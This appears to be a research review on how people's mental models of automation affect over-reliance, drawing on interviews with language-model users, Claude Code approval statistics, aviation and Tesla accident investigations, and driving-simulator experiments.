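Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, interviewed 36 graduate students at an American university, all but one of whom used language models. The students described a cycle that began again with each new failure. First, a failure, such as an invented fact, made them aware of a risk. They then took precautions, such as checking the output or not using the model for certain tasks. Finally, they justified accepting the remaining risk, for example by pointing to the time they saved or their fear of falling behind colleagues who used the tool.

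These findings are more encouraging about learning than the surveys of car owners. The students met failures often enough to learn from them, and they acted in response. But they kept using the tools, even though many of them thought the tools were harming their writing and thinking. Viana and colleagues conclude that continued use should not be read as a sign of satisfaction, and it should not be read as a sign of trust either.

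The justification stage matters most for over-reliance. A student who knows that a language model invents references may still submit them unchecked if the deadline is an hour away. The student's mental model is already accurate, so learning more about the language model wouldn't prevent this over-reliance, but a later deadline might.

The interviews relied on self-report, and participants may have remembered their precautions better than the times they skipped them. Only one of the 36 was a non-user, so the study also provides little evidence about people who tried language models and gave them up.

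### How approvals and interruptions change with experience

Usage records don't rely on users' memories. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published figures from Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software on the user's computer. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, but users could let it approve its own actions. The Decoder reported that new users did this in about 20% of sessions. A summary on jc-aiwiki put the figure at over 40% for people with 750 or more sessions.

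Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Rather than growing complacent, they may have changed how they supervised, letting the agent work and stepping in when something looked wrong, as a driver does with ACC, instead of approving every step.

Both trends also have more ordinary explanations. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic report reposted by The Greek Courier, notes that some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people changing the default to suit a preference for independence as they got to know the tool. Users who approve each step can refuse a bad one, but once they switch approvals off they can only interrupt the agent, so the change of setting would lead to some increase in interruptions even if users had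 become no better at spotting mistakes. Experienced users may also have given the agent harder tasks, on which it made more mistakes.

Then there is the matter of who reaches 750 sessions. Say that 100 people start using an agent. Sixty of them never switch on automatic approval and the other 40 use it in half their sessions, so the average is 20%. If 50 of the cautious users get tired of approving things and quit, while everyone else stays, the average among the remaining 50 people is

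(10 × 0% + 40 × 50%) / 50 = 40%

The rate has doubled although nobody has changed their behaviour. These numbers are invented, and the real rise probably reflects some learning too. To separate learning from changes in who is still using the product, Anthropic would have to follow the same people from their first session to their 750th and report how each of them changed. The same caution applies to long-standing owners of adaptive cruise control, since people who were badly frightened in their first month may have stopped using it permanently.

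The figures above describe an earlier version of Claude Code. Anthropic has since replaced the old default with an "auto mode" that lets Claude work for longer without stopping to ask. Anthropic's announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reported that users had been approving 97% of permission requests and suggested that reviewing them can become a habit. It also acknowledged that most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands.

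A user who approves 97% of requests may be supervising very well or not at all. If 3% of the requests were harmful, a user who read each one carefully and refused exactly the harmful ones would approve 97%. A user who refused 3% at random would also approve 97%, but would let through nearly all the harmful requests. Telling these users apart requires knowing which requests they refused.

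## Accident investigations: what operators expected before the failure

Most of the car owners and chatbot users in these studies came to no harm from their mistaken beliefs. Accident investigators start from a harmful failure and use recorders, wreckage and interviews to work out what the operator saw and expected. Operators compare the state they recognise with the state they predicted, and this comparison went wrong in different ways at Kegworth, San Francisco and Mountain View, and in the Boeing 737 MAX accidents.

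### Kegworth: a wrong diagnosis that seemed to work

On 8 January 1989, a British Midland Boeing 737-400 was climbing out of London towards Belfast when part of a fan blade broke off in its left engine. The aircraft shuddered and the pilots smelled burning. They shut down the right engine, which was working normally. *Report on the accident to Boeing 737-400 G-OBME near Kegworth, Leicestershire* (Trimble, 1990), the official British investigation, reconstructs how this happened.

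The commander took the controls and asked the first officer which engine was causing the trouble. The first officer said, "It's the le... it's the right one." About 19 seconds after the vibration began, the commander told him to throttle it back. The shuddering stopped within a second or two of the right throttle closing.

The pilots believed that the right engine was damaged and that throttling it back would end the shuddering. The shuddering did stop, but most probably because they had disconnected the automatic throttle a moment earlier, which let the left engine recover from a series of compressor stalls. Since the result matched their prediction, they had no surprise to explain.

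Their inference was better than it looks. Suppose they had begun undecided between the engines, and that the shuddering had a 90% chance of stopping if they throttled back the damaged engine and a 2% chance if they throttled back the healthy one. These figures are invented. Once the shuddering stopped, the chance that the right engine was the damaged one would be

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.02) ≈ 98%

Trimble thought it would have taken "an exceptional crew" to question the connection.

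But the calculation leaves out the engine instruments. The left engine's vibration indicator went to the top of its scale within two seconds and stayed there for about three minutes, but neither pilot seems to have noticed. The pointer was a small lit bar, close to a more prominent number in the same colour. The commander also seems to have learned on older aircraft that vibration indicators were unreliable, and his 737 training did not cover how much better the new ones were. Norman's observation that users mix up similar devices applies here to a single gauge.

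The commander remembered the smell and smoke clearing as soon as they shut the right engine down, and the left engine seemed to run normally at low power during the descent. Both wrongly gave the crew more reason to think the right engine was the faulty one. About seven minutes after the shutdown, the commander began to review the evidence, asking, "Now what indications did we actually get?" A radio message interrupted him and he didn't return to the question. The left engine lost power 2.4 nautical miles from the runway. The aircraft crashed into the embankment of the M1 motorway, and 47 passengers died.

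Many passengers had seen fire coming from the left engine, and many of them were puzzled when the commander announced that he had shut down the right one. None of them mentioned the discrepancy to the cabin crew. Three flight attendants had also seen the fire but said they hadn't heard the commander name an engine.

Trimble attributed the accident to the crew shutting down the right engine after a blade fractured in the left. Contributing factors included symptoms the pilots' training had not covered, a reaction that was too quick and contrary to that training, and the coincidence that persuaded them they had identified the faulty engine. If the instruments had really given no clue, throttling back one engine would have been a sensible first test, provided that the commander then tried the other, but after the first result he saw no need to do so.

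### Asiana 214: an autothrottle that stayed dormant

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, struck a seawall at San Francisco, and three passengers died. The aircraft had not behaved as its pilots expected. The weather was clear, the speed was on display, and nothing falsely confirmed their expectations, but they acted too late.

The pilot flying was a trainee captain, and the experienced captain supervising him was on his first flight as an instructor. The aircraft was too high on its approach. According to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), the report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, the pilot flying then chose an autopilot mode called "flight level change speed" in order to descend faster. Its findings, together with what the pilots told investigators, suggest this sequence:

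| Event | What the aircraft did | What the pilot flying seems to have expected |
|---|---|---|
| He selects flight level change | Starts to climb, because the selected altitude is above it | A faster descent |
| He disconnects the autopilot and pulls the thrust levers to idle | The autothrottle changes to HOLD and stops controlling speed | The autothrottle goes on looking after speed |
| Speed falls below the selected 137 knots | The autothrottle stays dormant | The autothrottle adds power |

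All three pilots in the cockpit told investigators they had believed the autothrottle would engage and maintain the approach speed. This belief had some basis. *Automation exceptions and flight path management*, by Cox, the NTSB's operations investigator on the case, explains that the 777's autothrottle has a "wakeup" feature that normally engages it and restores the selected speed if the aircraft gets too slow. The feature doesn't work in HOLD, a mode Boeing provided so that pilots could adjust the thrust by hand without switching the autothrottle off.

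Many other 777 pilots investigators spoke to did not know about the exception either. Boeing's operations manual was unclear about it, the airline's training slides left it out, and the simulator exercise showed wakeup working but not HOLD preventing it. One Asiana instructor had encountered the problem several times in flight and taught his students about it, including the pilot flying, but his warning never reached the manuals. The pilot had apparently heard the correct rule once and either never absorbed it or forgot it, as Javaux's account would predict for a condition that rarely matters.

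An informal habit at the airline may have helped keep pilots from noticing the exception. On visual approaches, Asiana pilots tended to turn off both flight directors, which display steering guidance, and then turn one back on. When both switches are off together, the autothrottle returns to controlling speed, but on flight 214 they were never both off at once. A pilot who had always completed this routine could have held the wrong belief about the autothrottle for years without seeing it contradicted.

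The pilots could have recovered without understanding HOLD. The word appeared in green on a display in front of each of them, the thrust levers were at idle, and lights beside the runway showed when the aircraft was too low. Cox counted 28 seconds from when the speed first dropped below 137 knots to when a pilot pushed the thrust levers forward. He found it hard to understand why nobody acted sooner.

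Part of the answer may be what they would have seen at 500 feet, where the airline's procedures called for a check. The speed had just reached the correct 137 knots and the aircraft was only slightly above the correct path, so a quick glance would have matched the prediction. But a glance could have missed that the speed was falling fast and that the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute instead of about 700.

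The NTSB attributed the poor monitoring of airspeed to expectancy, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. Its finding of probable cause listed the mismanaged descent, the pilot's unintended deactivation of speed control, the poor monitoring and the late attempt to climb away. It classed the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, and the inadequate descriptions of them, as contributing factors. It also wrote of the pilot's "faulty mental model", an unusually direct official statement that a wrong model contributed to an accident. The wrong model explains why he let the speed control lapse better than it explains why three pilots didn't check the speed, although people who think a machine is handling something have less reason to check it.

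### Mountain View: a fault the driver already knew about

Better knowledge of the automation might have saved flight 214, but Walter Huang seems to have had the relevant knowledge of his car's automation and still crashed. On 23 March 2018, he was driving to work in Mountain View, California, with Autopilot, Tesla's set of driver-assistance functions, controlling his car's speed and steering. Where an exit lane split off to the left, the car steered into the paved area between the lanes and hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. Huang died in hospital.

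KQED's *Apple engineer killed in Tesla crash had previously complained about Autopilot* reported, from documents the NTSB released, that Huang had told his wife that Autopilot had veered towards the barrier he later hit. The family's lawyer wrote that this happened in the mornings, when Huang was driving to work.

The car's records support this. GlobalSpec's *Why did a Tesla veer left before a fatal crash?* reports that investigators reviewed 15 days of logs and found a similar event at about 9:31 a.m. on 27 February. Autosteer, the lane-keeping part of Autopilot, turned the wheel six degrees towards the same area. The car detected Huang's hands on the wheel, and two seconds later the wheel turned back the other way. ABC7 News reported that the car had steered towards the spot on multiple occasions. The 27 February log is the strongest evidence, because reports of the other occasions rely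 partly on what relatives remembered Huang saying.

The crash happened 24 days later. The car detected no hands on the wheel for the last six seconds before it, in which the car would have covered about 190 metres. Insurance Journal's *Safety Probe Finds Tesla Driver Killed in Crash Reported Prior Autopilot Problems* (2020) adds that there was no sign of braking or evasive action. The driver had been using Autopilot continuously for nearly 19 minutes, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Fatal Tesla crash highlights risk of partial automation* (2018).

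The driver could have seen the lanes dividing and the car drifting left, but he probably wasn't looking. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* gives the probable cause as Autopilot steering into the area between the dividing lanes because of its limitations, and the driver's failure to respond. It attributes that failure to distraction, likely from a game on his phone, and over-reliance on Autopilot. It adds that the car's ineffective monitoring of the driver's engagement contributed to the crash.

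Huang appears to have met the first of the five conditions under which an accurate model could prevent over-reliance, knowing the limit, but not the fourth, paying attention at the time. His case is strong evidence that knowing about a specific failure isn't always enough, but weaker evidence about what he expected that morning. He may have forgotten where he was, or the car may have passed the exit safely often enough since February that he no longer expected trouble.

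Huang may also have had a theory about the fault. He was a software engineer, and Newser's *Driver killed in Tesla Autopilot crash had complained about Autopilot* reported that he had discussed a software patch with a friend who owned the same model. If he blamed a patch for the fault, he could reasonably have hoped that the next one would fix it, though nobody can now establish whether he did. His mental model may have been that the car steers at the barrier, or that it did so until an update fixed it, and a relative's memory of a complaint doesn't show which.

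### The 737 MAX: a function missing from the manual

The pilots of Lion Air flight 610 had no chance to learn the relevant limit of their aircraft's automation. Their Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*. Boeing had designed a function called MCAS to make the MAX handle like the previous generation of 737. It could lower the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Neither the flight manual nor the crew's training included MCAS, according to the Indonesian investigators' statement in PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds*.

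MCAS also broke a rule that pilots could otherwise count on. Barshi, Degani and colleagues, in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, explain that if the autopilot wrongly drives the stabiliser to push the nose down, pulling back on the control column trips a switch under the floor and stops it. While MCAS is active, that switch does nothing, because MCAS is supposed to work when the pilot is pulling back. A pilot may not know which system is moving the stabiliser, so behaviour that is entirely predictable to the designer looks random to the pilot. Rushby had this kind of design in mind when he argued that some surprises fit no plausible mental model.

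On flight 610, a faulty sensor on the left side of the aircraft gave too high a reading for the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. As the aircraft lifted off, the captain's control column began shaking continuously, which is a stall warning. Warnings then appeared that the altitude and airspeed readings on the two sides of the cockpit didn't match. The captain called for the unreliable-airspeed checklist, but the first officer had trouble finding it.

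When the pilots retracted the flaps, they armed MCAS without knowing it, and the nose started to go down. The captain extended the flaps slightly and corrected the stabiliser. If the flaps had stayed out, MCAS would have stayed off and the flight could have landed safely, but the pilots retracted them again.

From then on, the captain used a thumb switch on the control column to undo each MCAS command, and after 21 activations the aircraft was still flying. He then handed control to the first officer without mentioning how much correction he was making, and the first officer didn't correct enough. The captain's corrections had worked, but he apparently didn't know what was pushing the nose down, so he couldn't warn the first officer that it would keep happening.

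Indonesian investigators of the Lion Air Flight 610 crash found the design and certification of MCAS inadequate because it relied on a single sensor. They listed nine contributing factors, including the crew's communication and handling of the aircraft. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* reports that the investigators refused to rank the factors, and that one investigator said the crash would not have happened if any of the nine had been missing.

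Telling pilots about MCAS did not prevent a second MAX crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019. Barshi and colleagues note that the crew "supposedly knew" about MCAS and had refreshed their training in how to disable it. Unlike the Lion Air pilots, who couldn't have had an accurate model of the system, the Ethiopian Airlines pilots may have had a fairly good one.

### How much investigators can know about beliefs

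A flight recorder stores speeds and switch positions, but investigators have to infer what the operator believed. Survivors' memories are of limited help. The first officer at Kegworth could not remember which instrument readings had led him to choose the right-hand engine. None of the Asiana pilots could remember where the thrust levers had been.

Survivors may also supply reasons afterwards. The Kegworth commander said he had suspected the right engine because he thought the smoke was coming from the passenger cabin, whose air came mostly from that engine. This reasoning would have been fair on some other aircraft he had flown, but on the 737-400 some of the cabin's air comes from the left engine. The smell had also reached the cockpit well before he confirmed that there was smoke in the cabin. Trimble doubted that the theory had much influence in the few seconds available, and thought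 the commander had more likely accepted the first officer's answer. An investigator who accepted the commander's explanation would have attributed the accident to a wrong model of the air conditioning.

The evidence about what operators expected has larger gaps when the operators are dead. Barshi and colleagues suggest that the Lion Air captain may not have been fully aware of his own corrections, because the stall warning was shaking his hands throughout. They are open about how much of this is conjecture.

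The other large gap is failures that nobody investigates because someone dealt with them. Huang's correction on 27 February became known only because he later died at the same place. An Asiana instructor had encountered the autothrottle exception several times and landed safely, but it never got into a manual. The Lion Air aircraft had similar problems on the flight before the fatal one. That crew landed it, but the *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), by the Indonesian investigating committee KNKT, found that the crew left the defect entry incomplete and the fault went unrepaired. In all three cases someone had already coped with the failure, but too little of what they learned reached anyone who could act on it.

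Without those successes, accidents can't show how much accurate knowledge helps. Say that 90% of the drivers who pass a certain junction know that their cars steer wrongly there, and that these drivers crash once in 10,000 passes. The other 10% don't know, and crash once in 1,000. The share of crashes that involve a driver who knew is

(0.9 × 0.0001) / (0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.001) ≈ 47%

Suppose that nine in ten drivers know about a fault, and that knowing cuts their risk of crashing by nine-tenths. Nearly half the drivers who crash will still have known about it, so an investigator who looks only at crashes might wrongly conclude that knowing was useless. The Mountain View crash shows that a driver can know about a fault and still crash, but not how many drivers knew and avoided crashing. Experimenters who stage failures on a test track can measure this because they also count the drivers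 who brake in time.

### Hindsight and blame

The left vibration indicator at Kegworth seems to stand out to readers now because they know the left engine was the damaged one. The pilots, who did not know this, had two panels of engine readings, a shaking aircraft and a smell of fire. Dekker (2017) describes an "old view" of accidents, in which investigators explain a failure by finding people's wrong decisions and bad judgements. Investigators who know the outcome can nearly always find some.

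The official reports contain judgements of this kind. Trimble wrote that the readings "should have been apparent" to pilots who took more time, and the NTSB wrote that the Asiana crew should have abandoned the approach at 500 feet. Both statements are probably true, but they don't explain why crews with good records acted as they did. The investigators also looked for reasons beyond the crew. Trimble's 31 safety recommendations included a feature to draw attention to a vibration indicator at its maximum, and the NTSB asked for a simpler autoflight system as well as better training.

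A count of how often probable causes blame the operator would partly reflect differences in how agencies write their findings. The Asiana 214 report lists the pilots' actions in the probable cause and the confusing autothrottle among the contributing factors. The Mountain View report includes both Autopilot's steering and the driver's inattention in the probable cause. The Indonesian investigators declined to rank their factors.

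Members of the public judge drivers more harshly than these investigators did. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) reports an online experiment in which 250 people read about a car that had driven itself without trouble for a long time. The car then met a situation it couldn't handle and asked the driver to take over at once, but the driver failed to and crashed. Each person read one of five versions. In one, the driver was watching the road. In the other four, the driver was distracted either briefly or for longer, and either deliberately, such as by reading the news on the car's screen, or because their mind had wandered.

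Participants rated a distracted driver's awareness about 31 points lower than an attentive driver's on a 100-point scale, and they rated less aware drivers as less able to avoid the crash. But perceived ability had no detectable effect on how much they blamed the driver. They held the car about 65 points less responsible than the driver, and the manufacturer about 56 points less, and they shifted no blame to either when the driver was less able to act. Drivers whose minds had wandered got about as much blame as drivers who had chosen to read.

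Blaming a driver who was less able to respond can be consistent, because the experiment reduced drivers' ability only by distracting them. A participant could think that the driver had no chance in the final second but was still to blame for not watching the road before then. This reasoning works for the driver who was reading the news, but it is much weaker for the one whose mind wandered, since minds tend to wander when people supervise a machine that rarely needs them, and knowing the machine's limits doesn't prevent this.

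## Experiments that teach a system's limits and then stage a failure

Experimenters teach drivers what a system can't do, let them use it, stage a failure, and record who copes. Unlike accident investigators, they can count the drivers who avoid a crash as well as those who don't. These experiments are the most direct way to test whether an accurate mental model prevents over-reliance.

### Well-informed drivers in a simulator

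The best evidence that knowledge helps comes from the University of Iowa. In *The Impact of Driver’s Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies*, Gaspar, Carney and colleagues (2020) screened 231 people with four multiple-choice questions about ACC. Those who got none or one right were eligible for a "weak" group, and those who got three or four right for a "strong" group. The researchers excluded the 91 people who got two right, and ended up with 39 drivers in each group.

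They then widened the gap by training the two groups differently. The weak group saw short lists explaining how to switch ACC on, set the speed and switch it off. The strong group saw diagrams and detailed explanations, including the situations in which ACC fails. During a 20-minute practice drive, a researcher also answered the strong group's questions more fully. In a test straight afterwards, the strong group scored 92% on ACC's limits and the weak group scored 47%.

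Everyone then drove for about 40 minutes and faced the same series of awkward situations. Three were the ones Carney and colleagues later used with new owners, in which ACC did not respond to a slow motorcycle, a work zone or a car drifting towards the hard shoulder. Traffic in the next lane usually made it hard to swerve.

Among drivers who switched ACC off in these three events, those in the strong group did so sooner (p = 0.07) and kept further from the obstacle (p = 0.04). The strong group was also more likely to switch it off for the motorcycle, but nearly everyone in both groups switched it off for the work zone.

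The weak group had five collisions and the strong group had three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If each of the eight collisions was equally likely to happen in either group, a split at least this uneven would occur about 73% of the time. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, which published the study, concludes that the quality of a driver's mental model "clearly impacted driving safety and performance". The distances support that conclusion, but there were too few collisions to add much.

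Eighteen drivers in the strong group had also driven a car with ACC before, compared with three in the weak group, so some of the advantage may have come from experience or an interest in cars rather than from what the researchers taught them. The drivers' knowledge was also unusually fresh, because they took the test, which included a question about motorcycles, immediately before the drive. An owner may encounter a motorcycle a year after reading the manual.

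Across the two groups, drivers with higher test scores tended to switch ACC off sooner in all three events (correlations of −0.31 to −0.36). Leaving out people with middling knowledge tends to make such correlations larger than they would be among drivers in general. This may partly explain why Carney and colleagues found no reliable link among ordinary owners.

In a fourth event, the car ahead changed lanes to reveal a vehicle doing 30 mph, and this time ACC responded. Nine drivers in the strong group left ACC on, compared with 16 in the weak group. If the training had taught drivers to tell the cases ACC can handle from those it can't, the strong group should have had less reason to intervene here. The training may instead have made them warier of ACC in general. But their car was doing about 70 mph when the slow vehicle appeared, so even a driver who understood ACC perfectly might have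 preferred to brake.

### Drivers who crashed while looking at the obstacle

Volvo researchers got a much less encouraging result with a real car. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. In two of these, 76 drivers met an obstacle that the car would not avoid, and 21 (28%) hit it.

*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) describes how those two experiments worked. The car seemed to drive itself, but a safety driver in the back seat was controlling it. It followed another Volvo at up to 70 km/h for 30 minutes without any trouble. Beforehand, 16 of the drivers had read instructions and the other 60 had received more detailed classroom training. They learned that they had to supervise the car continuously, could steer or brake at any time, and might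 have to deal with hazards such as potholes and objects in the lane. If they looked away too much, the car reminded them to watch the road.

The obstacle was either a garbage bag or an inflatable car in the lane. Drivers could first see it as they came over a crest, about 11 seconds before reaching it. The car ahead then hid it until about 3 seconds (60 metres) before impact, when that car suddenly changed lanes. The automation did not brake or warn the driver. At 70 km/h, firm braking takes about 27 metres, so a driver had roughly 1.7 seconds after the lane change to start braking, or somewhat longer to steer round the obstacle.

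The drivers who crashed were not looking at their phones. In the last two seconds, all but one of the 76 participants kept their eyes on the road throughout. Nor did it help to make drivers hold the wheel, which the experimenters required of 30 of them:

| | Hit the inflatable car | Hit the garbage bag |
|---|---|---|
| Had to keep hands on the wheel | 5 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Free to take hands off | 3 of 15 | 9 of 31 |

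Overall, 30% of the drivers who had to hold the wheel crashed, compared with 26% of those who did not have to. About a third of the drivers who crashed never touched the wheel, and nearly half never tried to steer. Holding the wheel may matter more when the steering fails, since a driver who feels the wheel turn the wrong way can resist it by reflex.

### The expectation account

Victor and colleagues argue that these drivers saw the obstacle but expected the car to deal with it. In a follow-up analysis that Pipkorn and colleagues summarise, 95% of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the automation to act, although the experimenters had told them otherwise. Most said they hadn't realised they needed to act, or had realised too late.

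Pipkorn and colleagues went through the video frame by frame to see when each driver reacted. They compared the 46 drivers who reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the obstacle with the 26 who reported low trust. These are the median times before the car reached the obstacle:

| | High trust | Low trust |
|---|---|---|
| Driver looks surprised | 7.6 s | 7.3 s |
| Driver puts hands on the wheel (if they were off) | 1.2 s | 2.4 s |
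| Driver starts to steer | 1.1 s | 1.9 s |

The two groups noticed something odd at about the same time, but the high-trust group acted later. This is consistent with the groups differing in what they expected the car to do rather than in what they saw.

Pipkorn and colleagues suggest a mechanism. As a car approaches an object of width w at speed v, the object's image on the driver's retina expands at a rate of roughly

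w × v / d²

where d is the distance. A driver constantly predicts how fast the image should be growing and acts when it grows faster than predicted. Someone who expects the car to brake or steer will accept faster growth before stepping in. At a constant speed, the median high-trust driver started steering about 21 metres from the obstacle and the median low-trust driver at about 37 metres, so the high-trust driver had accepted an expansion rate about three times as high.

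Drivers may have expected the car to act, even though they had just learned that it might not, because half an hour of good performance outweighed the lesson. *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance* (Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin, 2021) describes a 2012 simulator study in which Makoto Itoh found that some drivers expected ACC to slow for a vehicle that had already stopped. Itoh suggested that they had often seen it handle vehicles that were stopping and assumed it would also handle stationary ones. The Volvo drivers had likewise watched their car follow another car perfectly, and may have inferred that it could detect whatever was in front of it.

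### Other reasons they may have crashed

All 21 drivers who crashed were in the high-trust group, and none of the 26 low-trust drivers crashed. However, the drivers rated their trust after meeting the obstacle. Those who watched the car hit it may have explained their inaction by saying they trusted the car, while those who swerved may have concluded that they never did. Pipkorn and colleagues accept that their results show an association and not a cause.

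Trust can't be the whole explanation, because 25 high-trust drivers avoided the obstacle. Another follow-up found that 70% of those who crashed had paid little attention to the road ahead during the previous half-hour. Just before the obstacle came into view, they were also looking at the road less than the other drivers (about 70% of the time against 86%). They may have been slower to understand what they saw because they hadn't been following events. This is compatible with the expectation account, since people who expect a car to handle hazards have less reason to watch the road, but it suggests a different remedy.

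The setting may have contributed too. There was no other traffic, the obstacles were soft, and an experimenter was sitting in the back, so some participants may have assumed that nobody would let them come to harm. Crash rates were almost identical for the garbage bag (28%) and the car (27%), which doesn't fit the idea that some participants thought a bag wasn't worth swerving for.

The most important limitation is that every driver received instructions. Without an uninstructed group, there is no way to tell how many of the 55 drivers who avoided the obstacle did so because of what they had learned. If half of uninstructed drivers would have crashed, the instructions prevented many crashes. The experiments are strong evidence that telling drivers about a limit isn't enough, but they don't show that it is useless.

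### When the description doesn't match the car

Russell and colleagues at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute varied what drivers learned about a car independently of what it could do. Their 96 drivers used a car with ACC and automated steering. Half learned that they would "likely need to intervene" in the steering, and the other half that they might need to "in rare circumstances". Within each half, some drivers got steering that kept the car centred and managed most curves, and others got steering that let the car wander from side to side and couldn't take curves unaided. The description was therefore misleading for half of the drivers.

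On public roads, drivers who had heard the favourable description had about three times the odds of keeping their hands off the wheel most of the time. For example, if 20% of the other drivers did this, about 44% of those who had heard the favourable description would. The estimated odds ratio is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 9.3). The car's actual steering ability made no detectable difference.

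The modest description made people keep hold of the wheel whether or not it was accurate. Later, on a test track, the researchers asked people to text or watch videos when they felt comfortable doing so. Among drivers with the good steering, those who had heard the favourable description looked away from the road for about one more second in every 15 than those who had heard the modest one. The favourable description was accurate for these drivers, so underestimating the steering kept drivers more attentive than a more accurate mental model did.

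Midway through the track session, each driver faced one of two unexpected events. For half of the drivers, a safety driver in the back seat used a hidden second steering wheel to steer the car over the edge line. For the other half, the vehicle directly ahead swerved to reveal another that had slowed from 40 to 20 mph. Neither the training nor the car's ability significantly affected how long it took to resolve the event.

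This is weaker evidence against training than it sounds. The two descriptions differed only on steering, so they were unlikely to affect how drivers responded to a slow vehicle. ACC could also slow the car for that vehicle, so leaving the braking to it was not necessarily a mistake. Several drivers who didn't brake said they had wanted to "see what the car would do". Afterwards, drivers kept their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road more, but their trust ratings didn't fall significantly.

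### Knowing the limit but not the remedy

Most staged failures require drivers to brake or steer, which they do every day. In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, Paula, Bauder and colleagues (2023) tested "phantom braking", in which an emergency braking system brakes hard for no reason and the driver has to take the unusual step of pressing the accelerator to override it.

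In a simulator, 25 of 32 drivers failed to press the accelerator during an emergency stop. Sixteen of the 32 had received the kind of information that car manuals give. Since only seven drivers succeeded, at least nine of those 16 must have failed. Pressing the accelerator during an emergency stop goes against what drivers have practised, and reading a sentence about it once is unlikely to overcome the habit.

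Paula and colleagues also cite research in which drivers who knew a system's limits and had experience using it could brake about as quickly as in manual driving. Both results make sense if knowledge helps mainly when drivers are already familiar with the response it calls for. To prepare drivers for phantom braking, an instructor would probably have to let them practise the response.

### Letting trainees see the system fail

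Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested whether experiencing failures works better than hearing about them. Participants supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and recommended a repair. Participants could check the aid by clicking on gauges, which stayed hidden until clicked so that the researchers could record which ones each person had looked at.

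Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) ran the first of these experiments with 24 participants. They warned everyone that the aid could fail, and during training the aid also gave some participants wrong diagnoses. These participants later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been warned, but still not completely.

The effect of training on whether people follow wrong advice is harder to establish. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), 21% of participants, about five people, followed the aid when it eventually gave a wrong diagnosis. If the two groups were the same size, the difference between them would have been statistically significant only if all five were in the same group. An experiment this small can much more easily show that training changes how much people check, which the researchers measured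 repeatedly, than that it reduces errors on a single wrong diagnosis.

In a companion experiment, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether people notice when an aid misses a fault. They again warned everyone, but this time one group trained with an aid that raised no alarm for two of ten faults. In the test, the aid detected nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the people who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to notice the missed fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training.

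When the aid missed another fault later in the session, the figures were 22% and 18%. One real failure had apparently taught the first group nearly as much as the other group had learned in training. Learning from a real failure is safe in a simulated spacecraft but could be fatal in a car, which is the argument for teaching the lesson during training.

Participants also became more careful only about the type of failure they had experienced. At the end of the session the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of participants followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. People who had experienced missed alarms looked at the gauges more often when there was no alarm, but they didn't check diagnoses any more thoroughly than the others. Similarly, in the earlier research, people who had experienced wrong diagnoses checked diagnoses more but didn't watch more for missed alarms.

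Bahner and colleagues take this as an encouraging sign that people can tell a system's functions apart. For trainers, though, it means that one dramatic failure won't make people suitably careful about every function. A driver who has seen ACC fail to respond to a motorcycle in a simulator may be no better prepared for automated steering that fails in a bend. The AAA Foundation has recommended introducing new drivers to a range of difficult situations, through experience or training. However, ITS Digest's *Exposure to Edge-Cases Helps Drivers Use ADAS* reports the foundation's caution that the simulator behind this advice involved almost no risk to the driver.

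### Checking the advice and following it anyway

Training people to check more will prevent errors only if the checking works. Manzey and colleagues gave 56 engineering students the same spacecraft task, most with an aid that diagnosed faults. When the aid first gave a wrong diagnosis, 18 students followed it. Seven of them hadn't checked everything they needed to. The other 11 had opened every gauge needed to prove the aid wrong but still sent the wrong repair order.

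People who caught the error spent much longer than usual on gauge readings that didn't fit the aid's diagnosis. Those who opened contradictory readings but still followed the aid spent no longer on them than they did when the aid was right. They seem to have checked the readings without taking them in.

In a second experiment, with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each person had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what they had looked at and what it had shown. The answers suggested three reasons why people accepted the diagnosis. Some checked too few gauges, some looked at the gauges without noticing that they contradicted the diagnosis, and some noticed the contradiction but believed the aid over the gauges. Training people to open more gauges addresses the first problem but may not help with the other two.

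Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, states that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That is fair if "prevent" means "eliminate", but training does have some effect, since the trainees who had experienced wrong diagnoses checked later ones more carefully.

People can also rely on a machine while knowing that they shouldn't. In 2007, Hall Beck, Mary Dzindolet and Linda Pierce distinguished two kinds of mistake in deciding whether to use automation. In an appraisal error, the user misjudges whether they or the machine would do the job better. In an intent error, the user judges this correctly but chooses the worse option anyway. Either error can lead to over-reliance or under-use.

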